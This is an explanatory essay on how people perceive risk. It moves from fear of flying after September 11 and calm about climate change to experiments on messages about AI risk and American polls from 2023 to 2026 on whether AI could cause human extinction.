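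Travellers had good reason to think that another attack was more likely than they had thought on September 10, because they had learned that an organised group could hijack four airliners in one morning. Suppose a traveller had previously thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a group was ready to strike about once a month. If the attacks were 500 times as probable with such a group as without one, that chance rises to about 1 in 3. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sharp rise in worry could be a reasonable response to the news.

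Even a 1 in 3 chance of monthly attacks would not have justified driving. It amounts to an average of one attack every three months, and at that rate driving is three times as dangerous as flying. The worry should also have faded quickly. If attacks came about once a month, three months without one would happen only 5% of the time, so by mid-December a traveller who began with a 1 in 3 estimate should have lowered it to about 1 in 40. Yet the surplus of fatal crashes was highest in January and March 2002, which is hard to explain as reasonable caution.

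Ayton and colleagues point out that it is easy to call the switch a mistake in hindsight. Fourteen weeks after September 11, someone tried and failed to blow up an American airliner, and two weeks after the London bombings there were four more attempted bombings, on three underground trains and a bus. If those attacks had succeeded and others had followed, avoiding planes and trains might have looked wise. The failed attacks show that the threat was real, but not that it was anywhere near large enough to make driving safer. In the United States, flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if an attack on the scale of September 11 had happened every month.

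The fear therefore carried some information. Someone who knew nothing about September 11 but noticed that many Americans had suddenly stopped flying would be right to suspect that flying had become more dangerous. But they couldn't have told from this whether it was twice as dangerous or a hundred times as dangerous. Including the hijackings in the ten-year record roughly doubles the estimated risk per flight, from 1 in 27 million to 1 in 13 million. An observer who assumed that everyone who drove had chosen the safer option would have to infer a risk of about 1 in 200,000.

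Some researchers deny that a stronger reaction to dread risks is a bias at all. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, compare an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for ten years, and argue that people may have good reason to react more strongly to the first. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, give an evolutionary explanation. A gene that makes its carriers cautious spreads or dies out according to how many carriers survive. Deaths that come one at a time average out, but a storm that kills many carriers at once sets the gene back much further. In their model, natural selection treats the death rate from such a disaster as if it were larger by a factor of

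α = −log(1 − p) / p

where p is the share of the carriers that the disaster kills and log is the natural logarithm. If p is 10%, α is 1.05, so the disaster counts for hardly more than its death rate. If p is 60%, α is about 1.5, and at 99% it is about 4.7.

McNamara and colleagues don't think this justifies avoiding planes today, unless a large share of someone's close relatives are on board. Their model is about genes, and they present no evidence on how strongly people feel. But if human dread evolved in this way, it would grow with the share of a group that a disaster could kill, even when the chance of the disaster stayed the same. Two people could then agree on the odds of a plane crash and of a plague but feel very differently about them, without either making a mistake about probability.

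## Climate change: why a gradual harm aroused little worry

After September 11, many Americans feared flying more than the odds justified. Climate change, by contrast, aroused too little worry. By 2006 climate scientists broadly agreed that global warming posed serious risks, but most citizens and officials were much less concerned. Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, tried to explain the difference in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006).

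According to the Association for Psychological Science, most Americans in about 2008 saw no need to worry personally about global warming, even if they believed it was happening or soon would. Some may have reasonably judged that the harm would fall on other people or later generations. Weber's explanation is that people encountered the danger in a form that rarely arouses worry, however likely the harm.

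### Two ways to learn about a danger

Weber argues that personal experience of a danger affects how threatened people feel much more than reading or hearing about it. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 gets a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures, and some then decide against it. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember thousands of vaccinations that caused no trouble, and they tend to recommend the vaccine strongly. Weber notes that experience isn't the only difference between the two groups, because doctors also think about public health while parents think only about their child.

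Almost everyone learned about global warming from descriptions, because serious effects were still rare in most places. Weber suggests that even farmers and fishermen might not notice enough change from one year to the next to become alarmed. Climate scientists had better information and more training in trusting statistics and models, and some had seen the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands firsthand.

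A description can still frighten people, as the account of a gruesome cancer did in the arsenic experiments. But descriptions of global warming mostly lacked the features that make people dread a hazard. A slow change in average temperature or rainfall seems familiar, and it seems controllable because someone who finds Miami too hot can move to Vancouver. Only the idea of a sudden, catastrophic change was likely to arouse dread. Weber argued for this conclusion but did not ask people to rate climate change on the nine scales.

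Delay also makes a harm harder to picture. People imagine a hurricane due tomorrow in concrete detail, but they think about coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years in abstract terms that arouse little feeling. The cost of preventing it, such as higher petrol prices, is immediate and easy to imagine. Dutt and Gonzalez found some support for the role of delay in an experiment framed around climate change. People who read descriptions of the options made more risky choices when the consequences would come late, but timing made no difference to people who learned about the options from experience.

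### Rare losses that never turn up

Experience can also mislead people about the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between two options for points worth two cents each. Half the students read each option's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click on a button showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and students could click for free as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

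In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Most students who read the description avoided the gamble, while most of those who clicked took it.

| How students learned about the gamble | Students | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
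| Read a description | 25 | 36% |
| Clicked to sample outcomes | 25 | 72% |
| Of these, saw the big loss less often than 10% of the time | 12 | 100% |
| Of these, saw it 10% of the time or more | 13 | 46% |

Most of the students who clicked stopped early. Across the problems, they drew about seven outcomes from each button, and someone who draws seven times from this gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. A larger sample would have helped only partly. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble like this, they will see the loss twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or not at all. Another 323 will see it more than twice and may become too cautious, though too much calm is the more common error.

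Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Because a rare event is unlikely to be among a person's latest few experiences, even people who have met one will usually give it too little weight, except just after it happens, when they will give it too much. Learning this way can therefore leave people too calm for years before a disaster and too frightened in the months after one, as Americans may have been in the autumn of 2001.

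Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the students had responded sensibly to what they saw, but had drawn samples in which the loss came up too rarely. The figures in the table partly support this, since the students who saw the loss often enough chose much more like those who had read the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond what unlucky samples can explain. The dispute matters for theories of choice, but much less for whether calm is good evidence, because on either account a person who has never met a rare harm will be too calm.

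The climate is also harder to learn about from experience than a button, because its odds change. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. Someone who has lived there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never having seen one. If the yearly risk had been 2%, that chance would still be 55%, so a long-term resident would probably have seen no severe flood at either level of risk. If the risk doubles next year, residents' past experience will not reflect the change.

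### Is there only so much worry to go round?

Worry about one danger may also depend on how many others people face. Weber proposes that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they become more worried about one threat they worry less about the rest. In an experiment by Hansen, Marx and Weber, Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worries from 0 to 10. In the second scenario, which added a forecast of bad weather for the season, they worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political situation was the same in both. Within each scenario, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of about −0.5).

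Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger, feel better and stop. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change their production methods, change their pricing or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. The evidence is mostly correlational. Hansen and colleagues found that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, but a farmer with a full grain store may need insurance less. If Weber is right, worry falls after the first step even when that step barely reduces the danger.

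The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the finite pool of worry, because a frightening new threat arrived quickly almost everywhere. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. They were almost evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK.

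People talked less about climate change, though they rated it about as serious as before. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months.

Their survey is a limited test of worry because it asked people how serious climate change was and whether it was real, not how worried they were. School climate strikes and large wildfires in Australia also occurred in the year between the two surveys, and might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because respondents who had heard of such events had not changed their ratings of seriousness any more than other respondents had.

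Sisco, Constantino and colleagues did ask about worry in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020). They collected about 20,000 survey responses, including 15,000 from people they followed over time, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about both more. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate, and the researchers concluded that "worry begets worry". One of the researchers who found this evidence against the finite pool was Weber, the psychologist who proposed it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), which covers the United States, Italy and China, is more cautious. It concludes that attention to climate change fell but worry did not.

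Smirnov and Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*. From 2019 to 2021, people posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter. That alone shows only a loss of attention. Their best evidence about worry is that the remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger, as described in Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But different people may have written those tweets, whereas the surveys followed the same individuals.

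*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those least affected. This is the opposite of what we would expect if war crowded out distant worries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis makes people more alert to other dangers. But the effect appeared only among people who gave the war the maximum score of 10, and some people may choose the strongest answer to every question. The survey also has no figures from before the invasion, so it can't show that anyone's worry rose.

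The idea of a finite pool of worry looks more convincing for priorities. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) compared yearly changes in the shares of Americans who called climate change and the economy top priorities. From 2008 to 2024, a rise of one percentage point in the climate share went with a fall of about 0.8 points in the economy share. The comparison covers only 17 pairs of years, and a recession could move both shares. European surveys offer partial support. Peisker's study of 25 of them, summarised in IIASA's *What makes people care about the environment*, found more concern about the environment where incomes were high and inflation was low.

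Fewer people may talk about climate change or consider it the top priority simply because something else has happened, so a decline in either number is not evidence that the danger has shrunk.

### Worry since 2006

The public is no longer calm about climate change. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Most people around the world are worried about climate change*, the 2007 Gallup World Poll found few people worried about it. In the foundation's World Risk Poll of 2019, over two-thirds of people saw it as a threat, and the figures for 2021 and 2023 were similar. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two polls used different questions, and people can see something as a threat without worrying about it.

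Weber had predicted that worry would rise once people began to experience the consequences, provided they connected them with global warming. The review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek gives this some support. In several studies, people who had lived through floods, heatwaves or other extreme weather saw climate change as a more immediate and serious threat than people who had not. But in a meta-analysis, Bergquist and colleagues found that such experiences had a small overall effect on beliefs about climate change, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the change since 2007. Years of news coverage, protests and political argument may have contributed as much, even if no single story affected the British respondents in 2020.

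Zaval and colleagues found that an unusually warm day could increase people's concern about global warming, although one day's local temperature is almost no evidence about the world's climate. Some of the increase in worry may therefore have been poorly founded, even though the danger was real.

The earlier calm was no better founded. Calm can be good evidence of safety when the calm person would have noticed the harm. If the vaccine gave one child in ten a high fever, a doctor who had vaccinated thousands of children would know, so her lack of worry is evidence that it doesn't. In 2006, someone in a town with mild weather could not check the scientists' predictions in this way. The worst effects they predicted were decades away, so the town would have looked much the same whether or not they were right. The resident's calm was about as probable in either case, so its likelihood ratio was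 close to 1. Asking a million more people in similar towns would not have helped, because they were all calm for the same reason.

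## Messages that raised worry about AI

People today know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, as most people knew about global warming in 2006. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested how much such descriptions matter by giving thousands of people articles, stories, headlines or a live talk about the dangers of AI, then asking what they thought.

A message about AI can give people a new reason to worry, such as the news that a respected scientist is alarmed. It can also raise their worry by making a danger they already knew about easier to picture, without giving them any reason to think it more likely. A study's findings partly depend on what researchers ask afterwards, because worry, judged probability and support for stricter laws can change separately.

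### Frightening and hopeful articles

A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, which the student had written, and the fourth served as a control. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because somebody misused them or because they got out of control. One article covered only the risks. Another took a more hopeful tone and described promising work to reduce the risks. The third began with fear and ended with hope.

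Participants then rated the risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a disaster was within five and ten years. The frightening article raised both the ratings of existential risk and the estimates of likelihood the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article.

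All three groups read the same basic account of how a catastrophe might happen, so the differences in their ratings look like an effect of feeling. The student also asked people which emotions they had felt while reading, and fear was the main link between the articles and the ratings. But the hopeful article contained news that the frightening one left out, and someone who learns that people are working on promising solutions has a good reason to give a lower estimate. The higher estimates may also have caused the fear, because a reader convinced by an argument for disaster is likely to feel afraid.

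Readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect, but it still changed their ratings the most. That is odd if they were only weighing its reasons, though a larger share of the article was also about the risks.

Support for new laws followed a different pattern. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to want a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they had more faith that regulation would work, but the difference was not significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. A rise in support for regulation was therefore not enough to tell which article people had read or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

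The student advises caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference in the writing could explain part of the result.

In an earlier study, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each, according to the *Paper Summary* by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival. Each group saw one news article or video, such as a CNN video of Stephen Hawking's warning or a 500-word explanation from Vox. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

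The survey had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in one survey can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. Still, the rise was not necessarily a mistake. When the Observatory's researchers asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, more than 90% did not mention AI. For many participants, the article or video may have been the first serious warning they had seen, and a warning from a famous physicist is some evidence. People who have never thought about a question also have no firm estimate, which may be why a single news item could raise the average by half.

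Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. A video isn't obviously better evidence than an article, so some of the difference may come from how it felt to watch them. But the videos also had different speakers and arguments, and Georgiadis did not compare a video with its own transcript. She also did not check whether the effect lasted, though the Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects did.

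### One victim or many

Tabi Ward's honours thesis came closer to separating feeling from information. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post by the research team, Ward and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem in statistics. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to match on features such as length and tone.

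Every story made people more concerned about the risks of AI, and the stories about one victim did so more than the statistics. The difference was 0.06 on the study's measure of concern, which was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but would be small on a five- or seven-point scale. People also rated the stories about one victim as more vivid, and vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the difference. The remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also asked people how controllable the risk seemed, since lack of control is part of the dread factor, but their answers explained almost none of the difference.

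The number of people deepfakes have harmed is a better guide to how common the harm is than one victim's story, yet people who read the figures ended up less concerned than people who read about one victim. Probability neglect could explain this result, and so could the availability heuristic, if a single memorable case makes similar cases seem common.

The researchers could not tell these apart because they asked people only how concerned they were, not how likely they thought the harms were. They also measured vividness without controlling it directly, so people who were already more alarmed by a story may have rated it as more vivid for that reason.

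Evidence is also mixed for the general idea that one identified victim moves people more than other victims do. Other researchers closely repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans, and found that people were no more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one. However, that experiment compared one victim with another, whereas Ward compared one victim with statistics.

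None of Ward's stories was about extinction, which has no victims yet. The closest was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the most compelling story, even though it was hypothetical and the others came from news reports. The team took this as encouragement to make even the largest risks vivid. One commenter on the post doubted that this would work, because very specific accounts of an AI takeover seem to backfire. Specific accounts are also less probable than general ones, since every added detail must also happen. A vivid account of one takeover might therefore make extinction feel more likely to some people and seem like science fiction to others.

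Messages can also make a danger feel closer by showing readers how it could affect their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, on science funding and satellite cybersecurity, in which an AI system simulated for each participant what a distant policy risk could mean in their own life. Compared with a text by an expert, the simulations made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The simulations also showed participants ways they depended on satellites or research without knowing it, so they gained new information as well as a feeling of closeness.

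### Headlines about extinction

If people have a finite pool of worry, warnings about extinction should make them less concerned about the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as some critics of the warnings argue. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

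Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answers. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

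| Question | Date and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
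| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which the headlines were not about. A general bad feeling about AI could explain this increase, just as a general feeling about nuclear power could explain the effect of the one-sided texts about it. But the increase was smaller in June and no longer significant.

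The capability question is an awkward measure of probability because people rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can be sure that a very powerful system could wipe out humanity and still think that it won't. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each. The question about likelihood within ten years comes closest to measuring judged probability, but the article gives a numerical estimate of the change in those answers only for immediate harms.

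None of these three questions was about worry either. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks posed by AI" than about future catastrophes, but the participants had rated immediate harms as more likely and more within AI's capabilities. Those ratings may well go with more worry, but Sjöberg's surveys found only a weak relation between worry and rated risk.

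Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms, even though they were told to assume that each had happened. Extinction would be far worse than any amount of biased software, but a ten-point scale can't show a difference that large. Some participants may also have been rating how real the outcome seemed to them, in which case their impact ratings partly reflected how likely they thought it was.

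The headlines may have given some people new reasons to worry. Someone who learns from a newspaper that experts fear extinction can sensibly give that testimony some weight. But five headlines on one side of a question also create an impression of agreement that a fair selection of news might not support, and the participants had no way to know how the researchers had chosen the headlines.

A message about extinction can raise people's ratings and still be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those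 about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for rules on AI. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations resemble Weber's account of why people are calm about climate change. A simpler explanation could be that people found the messages about extinction less compelling because they thought extinction less likely. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the participants only compared messages and nobody asked them how worried they were or how likely they thought extinction was.

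The ranking also complicates Ward's advice about vivid stories. The weakest message on mental health was a personal account of AI being a good therapist until it made the person doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its style. A vivid story about a stranger may not move people if they can't connect it with their own lives.

### An evening at Harvard

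A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 gave its audience about an hour of argument, more than a headline or short story has room for. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects advanced AI to cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

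Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could develop it largely without interference. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 89 filled in both surveys.

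The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times, and a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their answer.

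| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. The 29 increases and 6 decreases are that many times as probable under the hypothesis that people who change their minds tend to move upwards as under the hypothesis that they are equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the audience's estimates rose during the event, but it has no bearing on whether the higher estimates were more accurate or whether worry is evidence of danger.

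The table seems to fit the idea that people were responding to new reasons, since arguments should have little effect on someone who has already heard them. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, and it tended to rise more among those who gave a higher probability afterwards. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had updated its beliefs.

But a frightening idea is also most frightening the first time, so the same pattern could come from feeling. A moving story can also make people more confident. Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher, which isn't obviously explained by their learning arguments that the well-informed people already knew. Perhaps the well-informed had also heard replies that an hour's discussion didn't cover, or perhaps a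 strong first impression fades. A second survey some months later could have helped to show which, but there wasn't one.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People chose to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the danger at about 50% beforehand. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, and only ten people called themselves experts, two of whom changed their answer. Soares gave the talk and helped to analyse its effect, and Kestin moderated the event. Both surveys also included a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was so high at the start (93%) that it could hardly rise, though the share who strongly agreed went from 73% to 85%. Neither survey measured how worried or afraid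 people felt.

### Changing the feeling but not the facts

Of these studies, Ward's comes closest to changing people's feelings while holding information fixed. Both versions of each story described the same risk in a similar style, but the information still differed because one version told a particular person's story and the other gave statistics about many people. More importantly, the researchers then asked participants how concerned they were, so the result can't show whether vividness changes the probability that people give.

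The Oxford researchers did ask about likelihood, but their frightening article left out efforts to reduce the danger, so its readers had less reason for hope as well as more fear. The extinction headlines, the news videos and the Harvard talk all mixed arguments, testimony and alarm, and none of the researchers tested the same argument without the alarm.

A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers could present the same facts about AI vividly to some people and plainly to others, then ask each group for its worry and its probability. A stricter version would borrow from Johnson and Tversky's experiment with sad newspaper stories. If people who had just read about a fatal illness gave a higher probability of extinction from AI than those who had read something cheerful, AI could not be the reason for the difference. The size of the difference would show how much a person's mood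 that day can change an estimate that others might quote as their considered opinion.

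## Polls on AI and human extinction, 2023 to 2026

Unlike experimenters, pollsters do not choose what people read about AI before questioning them, and people have already absorbed years of news, films and arguments. Since 2023 pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, usually by asking how concerned they are and less often how likely they think it is. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked the same people about both worry and probability.

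An online survey of 2,407 American adults, adjusted to represent the adult population, asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of people chose exactly zero. A minority of very high answers can pull the mean far above what most people think. For example, answers of 1%, 15% and 62% have a median of 15% and a mean of 26%.

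The team also asked people how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all. Half of adults put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 15% or more, so at least 18% must have given that estimate while worrying only a little or not at all.

Some of them may have been consistent. The worry question was about daily life, and 2100 is far away, so someone could expect a disaster in the 2080s and still not worry about it day to day. Others may not have meant much by 15%. The researchers caution that people who answer in percentages don't necessarily understand what different percentages imply. If so, the stated probabilities are no more reliable than the reported worry.

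In the same poll, 59% agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. Many people who hardly worried about AI wanted governments to make reducing this risk a priority, or at least were willing to agree with a statement that prominent experts had signed.

### What changes the figures, and what doesn't

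A few weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans how likely extinction was, with verbal answers instead of percentages, and 66% chose "not at all likely". In June, half of Americans gave 15% or more. If opinion had stayed the same, at least 16% of adults would have to regard a chance of 15% or more as "not at all likely". A more plausible explanation is that the scale changed the answers. "Not at all likely" is an easy choice for someone who finds the idea far-fetched, while on a scale from 0 to 100 the same person can choose from dozens of numbers that feel small. The two questions may also have made people think about different periods.

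The order and context of questions mattered less. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It had just asked them about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about pausing AI development in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. After criticism that the earlier questions had primed people, YouGov polled another 1,000 people without them, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

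The second poll also asked how likely each cause was to end humanity. The table compares the two answers for six of the nine causes.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

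For most causes, the share of people who were worried is close to the share who thought the cause likely, which suggests that people's concern roughly followed their view of the odds or that both came from the same feeling. An act of God is the exception. More people thought it likely than thought AI likely, but slightly more people worried about AI. Perhaps some religious people expect God to end the world and do not dread it, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent.

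YouGov also found that only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, when it asked before naming any causes. Yet 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and anyone with that concern should also be concerned about the end of the human race in general. In the travel insurance study, people likewise paid more for cover against terrorism than for cover against every cause of death. YouGov calls its result an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Strictly, that fallacy is about probability, while the poll asked about concern. Naming a cause may simply have given people something to picture.

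Polls about AI and extinction nearly always name AI. In early 2026 YouGov instead asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. When people have to choose between dangers, they put others ahead of AI. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and they most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

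People's views on AI may also not fit together well. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Android Central (2025) reported in its headline on the same poll that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If a majority held each view, at least a tenth of respondents must have held both. The views don't quite contradict each other, since people could destroy humanity with an AI system less intelligent than themselves, but few respondents can have considered such scenarios before answering.

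### The figures in the autumn of 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Politico added the three together and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Leaving out those who called the risk moderate would have given 37%, and counting only those who said "almost certain" would have given 17%.

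Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported an even higher total, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could potentially" set a low bar, as did the question about AI's capabilities in the headline experiments.

The latest figure is lower. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). "High" may combine two answers, since a Czech report on the same poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes other risks as "high or very high".

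Before the summer, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and asked more directly about probability. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

| Poll | What people judged | Broadest total | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | 27% |
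| Politico, September 13 to 15 | The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% (at least moderate) | 37% (significant or almost certain) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% (at least somewhat) | 38% (very concerned) |
| ABC News, October 21 | The risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% (high) | 33% (high) |

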